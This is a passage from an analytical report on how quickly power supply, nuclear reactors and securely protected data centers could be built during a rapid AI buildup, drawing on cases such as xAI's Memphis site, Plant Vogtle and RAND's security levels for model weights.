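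PJM's experience shows how long it can take to settle connection rules for large power users, even when everybody wants an answer. PJM planned to cut power to large users that didn't bring matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, saying that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed to study power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). More than 13 months after Wright's directive, there is still no national rule. A one-year review would be a big improvement, but it would still take longer than most of the construction periods in AI 2027.

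PJM also gave up on an emergency power auction. In January 2026 the White House and several governors had urged it to offer new power plants 15-year contracts, with data center companies bearing the cost. The proposal was the closest thing in electricity to Operation Warp Speed's guaranteed purchases. It could have led developers to order equipment earlier, although the plants would still have taken years to build.

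The biggest legal change was the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA in the trade press), which the President signed on December 3, 2026 (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The act mainly overhauls permitting for energy and infrastructure. It changes permitting requirements in four environmental and historic preservation laws, expands federal authority over interstate power lines and speeds up approval of onshore and offshore energy projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026).

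The House passed the act 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor and 11 Republicans against (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026). Democratic leaders said it "guts" the main environmental review law and eliminates judicial review. Supporters included both clean energy and fossil fuel advocates, while many environmental groups warned of disaster (Gearino and Lavelle, *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions*, 2026).

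BAAJA should help data centers mostly by making it easier to build power lines and power plants that will open around 2030. *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026) also points to provisions that could change how data centers use on-site power and negotiate with utilities. But a data center on private land often needs no major federal permit, so for many projects the act doesn't speed up the slowest approvals. Three days before the signing, *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) described the rules facing developers as more fractured than ever.

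The government can avoid some local approvals by using its own land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It had set a goal of having data centers running on its land by the end of 2027, 29 months after it chose the sites. Part of that time goes to choosing developers by competition, which an emergency program could skip. Data centers may also be built on other agencies' land. *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*, an article in the data center trade publication DCD, lists 17 campuses among the proposals, which are still under consideration.

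Emergency orders take effect much faster. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a power plant to run when the grid is short of electricity. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, Wright used it to keep the plant open, and he has renewed the order repeatedly. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. These orders preserve or redirect capacity that already exists. In a takeoff lasting less than a year, they might be more useful to a government than any permitting reform.

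### Shortages and local opposition

A developer with every permit may still be unable to buy gas turbines. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large ones. By the end of 2025, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 GW, and it planned to be producing about 20 GW a year in mid-2026. At that rate, a new customer would wait about four years unless earlier customers canceled or the company expanded further.

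Transformers also cause delays. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, or about 30 months, and the wait for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid at 144 weeks. To expand production, manufacturers need more electrical steel and more workers who can wind the coils by hand, and governments cannot supply either quickly.

Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, finds that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, threaten even the big technology companies' high-profile projects. Martucci cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only 50 to 60 percent of planned data center capacity will come online as planned. Some of the shortfall is probably due to speculative projects, since developers announce more than they expect to build.

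Local opposition to data centers has grown quickly. Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, counted at least 25 projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local objections, about four times as many as in 2024. The canceled projects would have used at least 4.7 GW. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks the opposition, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025 alone. This figure includes projects that were only delayed, so it overstates the lasting loss.

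Objections to data centers are mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. They became a national political issue in the November 3, 2026 elections. *How BAAJA Would Benefit AI Data Centers* (Brown, 2026) says that dozens of moratoria on AI data centers passed around the country. Brown works for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, but DCD's *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe* also describes the elections as "anti-data center midterms". In October, a Virginia state senator had proposed a three-year statewide moratorium.

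Developers often move a canceled project to a county with less opposition, so 4.7 GW of cancellations doesn't mean 4.7 GW less computing capacity. The developer still loses its place in the utility's queue and has to restart local approvals. Opposition would matter more to a government that needed one particular site, for example because it was easy to guard.

### Building without waiting for the grid

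Data centers can avoid the longest waits by generating their own electricity on site. The best-known example is Colossus, xAI's data center in a former appliance factory in Memphis. xAI announced it in June 2024 and had 100,000 H100 chips running there by early September. Those chips need about 150 megawatts (MW). xAI says construction took 122 days.

The factory's existing grid connection could supply only about 8 MW. The local utility raised this to 50 MW over the summer, and xAI rented trailer-mounted gas turbines to make up the difference. It also installed large Tesla batteries, which smooth the sudden swings in demand when thousands of chips start and stop together. A new substation added 150 MW of grid power in May 2025, about a year after construction started. Waiting for the substation would have delayed xAI by roughly eight months.

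Much of this speed came from not waiting for permits. By the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, had counted 35 turbines on the site, with a total capacity of about 420 MW. xAI had no air permit for them and maintained that temporary turbines didn't need one. Residents of the mostly Black neighborhoods nearby objected to the pollution. In July, the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines (247 MW). Memphis was in effect an informal special zone, where the authorities enforced the rules after the data center was running.

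xAI's second Memphis site shows what happened at a larger scale. The company bought a warehouse there in March 2025 and put most of the turbines across the state line in Mississippi. In January 2026 Musk said that the site had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centers with satellite images, found that it had enough cooling for only about 350 MW.

Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, took a more conventional route. It uses the Texas grid and has a gas plant of about 360 MW on site. Stargate is OpenAI's data center program with Oracle and SoftBank. The developer at Abilene, Crusoe, began construction in June 2024, and the first two buildings, about 200 MW in total, were running by September 2025. Crusoe started six more buildings in March 2025 and scheduled them for mid-2026, which would bring the campus to 1.2 GW.

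| Site | Start | Power reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Memphis, first site | Spring 2024 | About 0.15 GW by September 2024 | 4 months |
| xAI Memphis, second site | March 2025 | About 0.35 GW by January 2026 | 10 months |
| Abilene, first two buildings | June 2024 | About 0.2 GW by September 2025 | 15 months |
| Abilene, full campus | June 2024 | 1.2 GW, scheduled for mid-2026 | About 2 years |

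All of these projects had a head start. xAI moved into existing buildings, and the energy company Lancium had announced the Abilene campus in 2021 and arranged much of its grid access before OpenAI needed it. The projects are still far faster than the queue figures would suggest, but slower than the Chinese site in AI 2027, which reaches 2 GW in about eight months. That is nearly six times the load that xAI's second site could cool after ten months.

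Small on-site turbines burn more gas per unit of electricity than a large modern plant. A site without a grid connection also needs backup generators in case of breakdowns, and a gas pipeline with spare capacity. Most companies therefore treat on-site generation as temporary power until they get a grid connection.

### How tight a limit is power?

Epoch AI argued in late 2025 that power limits American AI less than most people think. Its main reason was that electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of running an AI data center, so companies can afford power that would be too expensive for an aluminum smelter. Their options include gas turbines, solar panels with batteries, and grid connections that let the utility cut them off at peak times.

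Dean's forecast for 2027 implies a cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of data center, mostly for chips. Spread over five years, that is $6 billion a year. Electricity for a gigawatt running around the clock, at $60 per megawatt-hour, adds about $530 million a year, or 8 percent of the total annual cost. If the price of electricity tripled, that total would rise by about a sixth. A company with chips ready to install would lose about $3 billion worth of their useful life by waiting six months for cheaper power.

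Flexible demand may be the cheapest source of capacity. Utilities build the grid for the few hottest and coldest hours of the year, and much of it is underused the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025) estimates that the existing American system could serve 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by an average of 0.25 percent over the year, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours. The estimate covers generation but leaves out bottlenecks on particular power lines, so the real figure would be lower, perhaps much lower in places with congested grids, such as northern Virginia.

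A training run can pause for an hour with little harm. Serving live users is harder to interrupt, although a company can shift some of that work to another region. A data center with batteries or generators needn't pause at all. In the opinion piece *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, Savalia (2026), an electrical engineer, predicts that customers who are ready to be flexible will get power sooner.

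The argument's weak point is that what works for one company may not work for all of them at once. xAI could outbid others for a few dozen turbines, but if every AI company tries this, the price rises and the number of turbines stays about the same until the factories expand. Epoch AI answers that the companies don't all need turbines. American developers planned to install about 24 GW of batteries and 44 GW of solar in 2026, and both industries can expand faster than turbine makers can. However, solar power takes a lot of land and needs long-duration batteries or backup generators to keep a data center running through a cloudy week.

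Epoch AI's argument probably holds for the next few gigawatts at each company. Power constraints have delayed data centers and made them more expensive, but they haven't stopped the boom, and the biggest builders have treated a lack of grid capacity as a problem they can pay to solve. The argument is weaker for a takeoff that requires tens of extra gigawatts within a year of a government's decision. Nobody has added power for AI that fast, and companies use up the cheap options first, such as spare grid capacity and idle factories with good connections.

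### Special compute zones

Several proposals would have the government combine these shortcuts in one place. Under the Institute for Progress's plan for special compute zones, the federal government would help AI companies build clusters of several gigawatts in areas where it had already cleared permitting obstacles. OpenAI proposed similar "AI economic zones" in 2024. Federal land is the obvious place for such zones because county zoning mostly doesn't apply there and the government could complete one environmental review for the whole zone.

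The DATA Act, a bill from Senator Tom Cotton, would relax federal rules for a type of power supply rather than for a place. According to Mondaq's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the future of data center development*, companies could build their own generation and wires, exempt from some of those rules, if they paid the full cost and stayed completely disconnected from the grid. These conditions would protect other customers from higher bills. But staying disconnected would rule out the method that worked in Memphis and Abilene, combining on-site and grid power, and would waste spare grid capacity that flexible demand could use.

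If a government gave a company a federal site beside a large gas pipeline, with all permits already granted, the company would save the year or more that zoning, environmental review and grid studies can take. It would still need turbines. Generating 2 GW on site would take nearly 70 small turbines of about 30 MW each, plus spares, and the company would have to compete with other buyers for them.

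The government could get around the shortage for its own projects by giving the zone's orders priority under the Defense Production Act. GE Vernova makes large turbines in South Carolina, where such an order is binding. Half of the 20 GW a year it planned to produce would power five data centers of 2 GW each. The utilities and foreign governments that had reserved those turbines would have to wait, and some American regions might run short of electricity. Large turbines also have to go into proper power plants, which usually take two years or more to build once the site is ready.

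A zone's first gigawatt could therefore come perhaps within a year if the government found an existing industrial building and enough small turbines. Ten gigawatts in the same time looks out of reach without taking electricity from other users. In an emergency, a government might order factories to shut down at peak times and give their power to AI. The US government used similar authority to stop civilian car production in 1942. Redirecting power would take weeks where the substations and power lines were already in place, but it would be far more unpopular than building a new power plant.

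## Nuclear power plants

A large nuclear reactor that the American government orders today would almost certainly be finished too late for an AI takeoff this decade. The country's two newest, Units 3 and 4 at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, took 15 and 16 years from contract to operation and cost more than twice the original budget. State regulators monitored the work from 2009 until the end, which makes Vogtle one of the best-documented cases of slow construction. But reactors differ from data centers in ways that affect how long they take to build, so Vogtle may not be typical of big American projects.

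### Vogtle 3 and 4

Georgia Power and its three partners chose the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor design of about 1.1 GW that nobody had built before. In a 2023 filing to its state regulator, Georgia Power describes the 2008 contract as essentially fixed-price. Westinghouse and a construction firm would design, supply and build the reactors, and bear most of the risk if the work took more labor or material than they had estimated. The state approved the project in March 2009, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, approved it in February 2012.

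Plant Vogtle's owners expected to pay about $14 billion for two new reactors and to have them running in 2016 and 2017. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024) reports that they started in July 2023 and spring 2024, about seven years late. The Department of Energy's *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2024), its main study of new reactors, puts the final cost at about $32 billion. An Associated Press calculation in Newsday puts it at nearly $35 billion, including the $3.7 billion that the owners received when Westinghouse left the project.

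Part of the overrun came from low initial estimates. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that opponents and some of the regulator's staff called the schedule and budget unrealistic from the start. But construction was also slow. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, dates its formal start to March 2013 for Unit 3 and November 2013 for Unit 4, and each unit then took more than ten years. The government could have saved at most the five years before those dates by waiving every approval, and the builders needed part of that time for design and site preparation.

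### Why Vogtle took so long

*Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* lists seven root causes, and the Department of Energy considers all of them except the pandemic mostly within the project leaders' control. The most damaging cause was probably starting construction before the design was complete.

Vogtle was the first plant to use a newer NRC procedure, in which the regulator certifies a standard design and then issues a single license to build and operate the plant. The procedure keeps owners from having to reargue safety questions after spending billions, as they did in the 1970s and 1980s. However, it makes changes harder, because even a minor departure from the certified design can require a license amendment. Vogtle's builders were still working out details on site and had to file about 200 amendment requests.

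*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one design error raises costs. A supplier finds a mistake in a drawing and sends it back for correction. The factory loses production time, and the construction crew waits for the part. The owner pays the engineers, the factory and the crew for the lost hours, and pays more interest on its loans.

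Westinghouse had planned to avoid delays by making large sections of the reactors in factories, as the wartime shipyards did with Liberty ships. The ships had a fixed design, but at Vogtle the drawings changed after fabrication had begun, and the sections arrived late, incomplete or without the required quality paperwork. Managers eventually accepted unfinished sections and had workers complete them on site.

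Workers then had to redo much of the work. In some periods, 40 to 80 percent of tested components failed. The country hadn't built a large reactor from scratch in decades, so few electricians and pipefitters had nuclear experience. Half the electricians left between Unit 3 and Unit 4. In 2020 and 2021, the project used 1.3 to 1.4 hours of labor for every hour planned.

The fixed price protected the owners for a while, but the losses drove Westinghouse into bankruptcy in 2017. Southern Nuclear, Georgia Power's sister company, took over management and hired the construction firm Bechtel to finish the work. It also raised the cost forecast to about $26 billion, much closer to the final figure.

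The regulator's share of the blame is harder to establish. Forsyth and colleagues modeled the difference between a well-run American reactor that opened in 1987 after 72 months of construction and a typical one that took 98 months. They attribute 48 percent of the extra cost to rework, 30 percent to low productivity, 18 percent to interest and 4 percent to late supplies. They attribute 36 percent of the extra construction cost from rework to the regulator, but only because they assume that it caused all the rework resulting from unfinished designs. At Vogtle, the owners and Westinghouse chose to start with an unfinished design, so this assumption seems to overstate the regulator's responsibility.

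Commissioning went much faster for the second reactor. Unit 3 took 783 days to get from the first pressure test of its cooling system to the early stages of startup, while Unit 4 took 288, according to milestones in the Department of Energy's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2024), a slide summary of the department's study. This is good evidence that experience speeds up commissioning. But the crews gained that experience on a nearly identical reactor next door, and many have since moved on to other work.

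### How delay becomes cost

A utility borrows money to build a reactor and earns nothing from it until it runs, so interest builds up on everything spent so far. If a utility spends an amount C evenly over T years at an annual interest rate r, the total cost on opening day is C × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + r)). At 7 percent, a plant with $10 billion of construction spending costs $11.9 billion if construction takes five years and $14.8 billion if it takes eleven, and the $2.9 billion difference is all interest.

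Delays near the end are the most expensive, because by then the utility has borrowed almost the whole sum. If the eleven-year plant in this example sat finished for one more year while the utility waited for a permit, the interest would be about $1 billion.

At Vogtle, the forecast for financing costs doubled from about $4 billion in 2013 to $8 billion. This increase was less than a quarter of the total overrun. The rest was mostly the direct cost of extra work and of keeping thousands of people on site for years longer than planned.

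A government running a crash program could ignore interest, since it would care about the completion date and not the price of electricity. But in peacetime, the cost of delay discourages other companies from building. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy notes that three other utilities spent millions of dollars on licenses for AP1000s but never built them. Without further orders, the industry loses the skills it has just paid to regain.

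### Other reactor projects

The owners of South Carolina's V.C. Summer plant were building two AP1000 reactors while Vogtle was under construction, but abandoned them in 2017. Nucleation Capital, a firm that invests in nuclear energy, puts the money spent at $9 billion and notes that two executives went to prison for lying about cost and schedule. In late 2025, one of the owners began talks with the investment company Brookfield about finishing the reactors. The table compares Vogtle with reactors in other countries.

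| Reactor | Construction begins | Operation | Time | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3, United States | March 2013 | July 2023 | 10 years | 7 |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | August 2005 | Spring 2023 | Almost 18 years | 14 |
| Flamanville 3, France | December 2007 | December 2024 (first power) | 17 years | 12 |
| Hinkley Point C, first unit, Britain | December 2018 | 2029–31 (January 2024 estimate) | 10 to 13 years | 4 to 6 |
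| Shin Kori 1, South Korea | June 2006 | February 2011 | Under 5 years | Under 1 |
| Shin Hanul 1, South Korea | July 2012 | December 2022 | 10 years | About 5 |
| Barakah 1, United Arab Emirates | July 2012 | April 2021 | Almost 9 years | About 4 |

The three European reactors use the same French design, the EPR, and had many of Vogtle's problems. Olkiluoto was the first of its kind, and work started before the detailed design was ready. At Flamanville, the French utility EDF had to redo faulty welds in the main steam pipes. Later copies aren't necessarily easier to build, because national rules differ. EDF says British regulations required about 7,000 changes to the design for Hinkley Point C.

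South Korea shows that a democracy can build reactors on time. Shin Kori 1 took 56 months to build. It was one of a long series of similar reactors that the same state-owned utility had ordered from mostly the same companies. Construction in Korea has since slowed down. Investigators found in 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for cables, and builders had to replace some cables they had already installed. The government elected in 2017 also wanted to phase out nuclear power. A country's execution capacity can therefore fall within a decade, even when most of the companies and workers remain.

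The Emirates had never built a reactor when they bought four from South Korea in 2009. Korea also supplied much of the management and workforce. The first reactor opened four years late, partly because the plant's operators needed more training, but all four were running by September 2024. Together they supply 5.6 GW. Even at the higher estimates, around $32 billion, they cost about as much as Vogtle's owners paid for 2.2 GW. The Emirates also relied on migrant labor and faced little organized opposition, so an American government couldn't copy everything they did.

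### The goal of ten large reactors

In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders to revive the nuclear industry. One of them, Executive Order 14302, set a goal of having ten large reactors with complete designs under construction by 2030. Another told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The NRC has since become faster. In December 2025 it finished its safety review of a planned TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, roughly nine months ahead of its original schedule. The license for Vogtle had taken almost four years.

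The main step toward the ten reactors came in June 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) announced $17.5 billion in conditional loans. The loans would pay for the parts of ten AP1000s that take longest to make, such as pressure vessels and steam generators, before the utilities are ready to build. Westinghouse and a partner would first have to put up $1 billion for each pair of reactors. The department expects buying the parts early to bring the reactors forward by up to three years.

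Ordering parts early makes sense if they are on the critical path, but rework and a shortage of skilled labor hurt Vogtle more than late parts did, and the loans don't cover construction. The department also can't use a priority order to speed up every supplier, because some are abroad. As of 2024, no American plant could make forgings large enough for an AP1000, according to *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff*, so the builders had to import them.

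It is not yet known whether the 2030 goal will be met. *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (McDermott and Daly, 2026) reports that the government had not named the sites and that officials expected the plants to start operating in the mid-2030s. If all ten opened then, they would supply 11 GW, a third of the power demand that AI data centers add worldwide in 2027 alone in Dean's compute forecast.

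The goal is ambitious but not absurd by historical standards. The United States connected 12 reactors to the grid in 1974, even though reactor designs then were much less uniform than ten identical AP1000s would be. The Department of Energy estimates that the next pair of AP1000s would cost a little over half as much per kilowatt as Vogtle, before interest, because Vogtle already paid to finish the design and train workers. That estimate is untested because nobody has built the next pair.

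### Test reactors by July 4, 2026

Executive Order 14301 set a much earlier deadline. It directed the Department of Energy to authorize at least three test reactors, with the goal of each reaching criticality by July 4, 2026. Criticality is the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself.

The department met the goal. Reactors from Antares, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy reached criticality in June, and Aalo Atomics followed early on July 4. A fifth reactor, from Oklo, reached criticality a month late, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026). The Department of Energy (2026) reports that Aalo said it had gone from groundbreaking to a chain reaction in eight months. Valar's founder said its site had been empty nine months earlier.

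Much of the speed came from a different approval process, in which the Department of Energy authorized the reactors itself, so they didn't need an NRC license. The department also found extra reviewers where it could. It says seventeen people from the office that cleans up old nuclear sites helped check whether the first four reactors were ready to start.

All four reactors that met the deadline did so at "zero power", meaning the chain reaction produced almost no heat. A reactor at zero power generates no electricity and needs hardly any cooling. A commercial AP1000 produces about 3,400 MW of heat, which its owner has to remove safely for decades, including during accidents. This requires the steam generators, pumps and heavy containment building that took so long to build at Vogtle.

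The test reactors are also tiny. ExchangeMonitor's *Valar Atomics becomes second company to have advanced unit reach criticality* (2026) reports a planned output of 5 MW for a commercial version of Valar's reactor, so it would take 220 to match one AP1000. Antares expects to generate electricity in 2027 and to put reactors on military bases in 2028, according to the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone*. Commercial reactors will still need NRC licenses, and several of the companies planned to start applying in late 2026.

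The program is good evidence that the government can get small experimental projects approved and built within about a year if it has a deadline and cares about meeting it. It is much weaker evidence about large reactors, where approval was only a small part of the delay. Small reactors could eventually avoid some of Vogtle's problems if companies make hundreds of identical ones in a factory, but the companies would have to build and staff that factory first.

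### Restarting and upgrading existing plants

Reopening a closed plant is much faster than building a new one. Constellation, which owns the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, agreed in September 2024 to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft. It first planned the restart for 2028 and later moved the date to 2027. Google made a similar agreement in October 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, with power due in early 2029. A third restart project, Palisades in Michigan, has federal loans but no single technology company as its customer.

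Even restarts can run late. Palisades' owner, Holtec, missed its end-of-2025 target for restarting the plant after inspections found worn and cracked tubes in the steam generators. The three plants total about 2.2 GW, and few other closed American reactors are intact enough to reopen. Restarts are therefore a useful one-time gain, about enough to power one data center the size of the Chinese site that AI 2027 describes for early 2027.

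Owners can also get more power from running reactors by replacing equipment, or by measuring heat output more precisely so they can safely operate closer to the limit. American plants added about 8 GW this way between 1977 and 2021, and estimates of how much more they could add range from 2 to 8 GW. Canary Media's *The DOE announces $5B loan to Constellation for nuclear uprates* reports on a conditional federal loan in 2026 for such work at 15 reactors. Unlike new reactors, these upgrades need no new site and usually no new grid connection.

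### Do nuclear delays predict other delays?

Nuclear plants can serve as a guide because most of what went wrong at Vogtle had little to do with radiation. Managers started before the design was ready, wrote a poor schedule and couldn't find enough skilled workers. Berlin's airport and TSMC's first Arizona fab had some of the same problems. The Department of Energy describes cost overruns as a feature of most megaprojects, so a forecast that an emergency data center program will avoid them needs an explanation of why its managers would do better.

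The case against comparing reactors with data centers is that the same mistake delays a reactor much longer. If a contractor installs a faulty cooling unit in a data center, workers can replace it while the next hall opens. A similar fault in a reactor's safety system can stop the whole plant from starting until engineers have corrected it, documented the repair and satisfied the regulator. A reactor also produces nothing until nearly all of it works, whereas a data center campus can open one building at a time.

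Repetition matters at least as much. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, and a gas plant uses a turbine that its manufacturer has already sold to many other customers. Workers learn within a single project, and a company can correct a mistake in the next unit a few weeks later. At Vogtle, the second new reactor was a year behind the first, and the owners did not build a third. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg's data on thousands of projects fit this explanation, since nuclear projects have some of the worst overruns and solar projects some of the smallest.

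Vogtle is a poor base rate for building ordinary data halls. Each of its 1.1 GW reactors took more than ten years to build, while the developer of Stargate's Abilene campus planned to build 1.2 GW of data center capacity in about two years. Korea's successful approach, in which the same teams repeatedly built a finished design, is more relevant because AI companies already build their data centers in much the same way.

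Some projects in the takeoff scenarios look more like Vogtle. The first AI-designed robot factory would be a new type of plant, and its design might keep improving during construction. An AI could finish the drawings faster than Westinghouse did, which would remove one of the main causes of delay. But if it revised them every week, the builders would face the problem Ford had at Willow Run when the Army kept changing the bomber. A forecaster could use nuclear construction times as a pessimistic case for projects like this, and shorten the estimate if the government agrees to freeze the design before work starts.

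## Facilities secure against foreign intelligence services

A government that falls behind in AI can build a better model or steal one. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies it can run the model without repeating the research that produced it. Protecting the weights from the best foreign intelligence services requires isolated networks, hardened buildings, trustworthy chips and vetted staff. Published estimates of how long this would take range from about one year to five. AI 2027 assumes about one year, and in its scenario the main effort begins only after China has stolen a model.

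### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating an AI developer's security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The scale ranks attackers by their resources, and a developer's level depends on the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
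|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 people |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies, in routine operations | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

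A developer can reach SL3 mostly through good practices, which include limiting who can access the weights, making those people work through software that can't easily copy the file, guarding the data center and watching for disloyal staff. SL4 also requires changes to the equipment. The weights must sit on isolated machines, hardware must limit how fast data can leave, and nobody may bring other devices near the machines.

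SL5 requires a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, and protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. Hardware and software must come from inside the organization or an extremely reliable supplier. RAND also asks for eight independent layers of defense, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3.

Limiting outgoing data protects model weights because they are so large. A hypothetical 2-terabyte model would take about six months to copy out through a connection capped at one megabit per second, which gives defenders time to notice. The cap would not protect a research idea that fits in a few lines of code, because it could be sent out almost instantly.

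Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 is therefore an informed guess about what would stop such an operation, and a company could work for years to reach it and still have its model weights stolen.

### What has to be designed in

Within weeks or months, a company can make a running data center more secure by cutting the number of people with access, requiring two people to approve sensitive operations, closing outside connections and hiring guards. Changing the walls, the power supply or the chips is much harder. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that draws on 21 experts, finds that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some features are impossible to add later.

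The most detailed public specification for SL5 is the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security staff from the leading AI companies. It concentrates on measures that take years to arrange and "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". The draft requires the weights to be kept in an enclave inside a single building. Every computer with a network path to protected material, including those in remote offices, has to be in a room that meets the intelligence agencies' construction rules. Such a room has an unbroken shell of walls, floor and ceiling, no windows unless safety codes require them, shielding against stray radio signals, and no wireless devices. People enter through interlocking doors, and two authorized staff have to be present at all times.

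The draft also requires AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server or has physical access to it. Current chips don't meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on the server's main processor for part of this protection. Chip designers need years to add such features, so a company that fills a data center with today's chips has probably limited its security until it replaces them.

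The American embassy in Moscow shows how badly a retrofit can go. Construction of a new office building began in 1979, and Soviet workers hid listening devices in its structure. The United States stopped the work in 1985, eventually replaced the top two floors with four new ones, and opened the building in 2000. Espionage caused the entire delay. The owner of an AI data center has more control over construction, but still buys some components from China. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the report *America's Superintelligence Project* also predicts that China will delay shipments of generators and transformers if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence.

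SL5 would also slow down research. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside the enclaves and make staff carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. They concede that moving data this way might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A company whose largest cluster spans several campuses might therefore have to build a new one at a single site, a far bigger project than adding guards and shielding.

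### Estimates of cost and lead time

A 2024 RAND report concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the work might take years. SecurityWeek's summary of the report said the necessary measures could take up to five years. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4. Thiergart wanted the infrastructure for SL5 in place within one to two years and thought the effort was already about three years late.

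Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo proposes a national program lasting two to three years. The government would first study whether it could convert existing sites, then build small pilot centers that run finished models but don't train new ones. After that, it would build full-scale facilities, which it would own and contractors would operate. Nevo estimates that this last stage would cost tens of billions of dollars.

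Much of the tens of billions may be for chips and buildings that a company would buy anyway, since Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 implies about $30 billion per gigawatt for an ordinary AI data center. Nevo doesn't say how much of the total is for security.

The SL5 Task Force distinguishes between preparing for SL5 and switching to it. It wants the leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. The six months apply only after years of work on the buildings, chips and staff, which a forecaster could easily overlook.

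The estimates have become more optimistic for data centers that run trained models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is good enough to build a purpose-built SL5 center of this type now. Its users would have to accept fixed software, few connections and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which wouldn't cover a company that retrains its models every week. The next step is detailed design and a prototype, so nobody has yet tested RAND's conclusion by building such a center.

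Builders also lack a final standard. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified sites, current data center standards rarely require enough control of stray emissions. In July 2026, NIST, the federal standards agency, held workshop sessions on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a government framework (NIST 2026). A company that started an SL5 campus now would risk repeating the mistake that hurt Vogtle, where construction began before the design was settled.

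Who would pay is also unclear. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most, and joint public and private investment ranked sixth. The argument for it is that states can mount attacks no single company can handle, and that some defenses make no commercial sense for one company alone. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for a firm that sells security testing to AI companies, but RAND and Nevo reach much the same conclusion about government help. The money could come through a contract for protected capacity, as in the Secure Enclave program for chips. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* instead proposes faster permits in exchange for security commitments.

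### AI 2027's security forecast

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, assigns security levels by date. It splits RAND's scale in two because model weights and research secrets need different defenses. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from stealing them within two months. For secrets, it must keep the attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes of the past month's findings.

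| Period | Leading US company, weights | Leading US company, secrets | Leading Chinese project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Level 2 | Below level 3 | Little investment in security |
| 2026 | Level 3 | Below level 3 | Level 3 for weights |
| Mid-2027 | Level 4 | Access cut to about 200 people | Level 4 for secrets |
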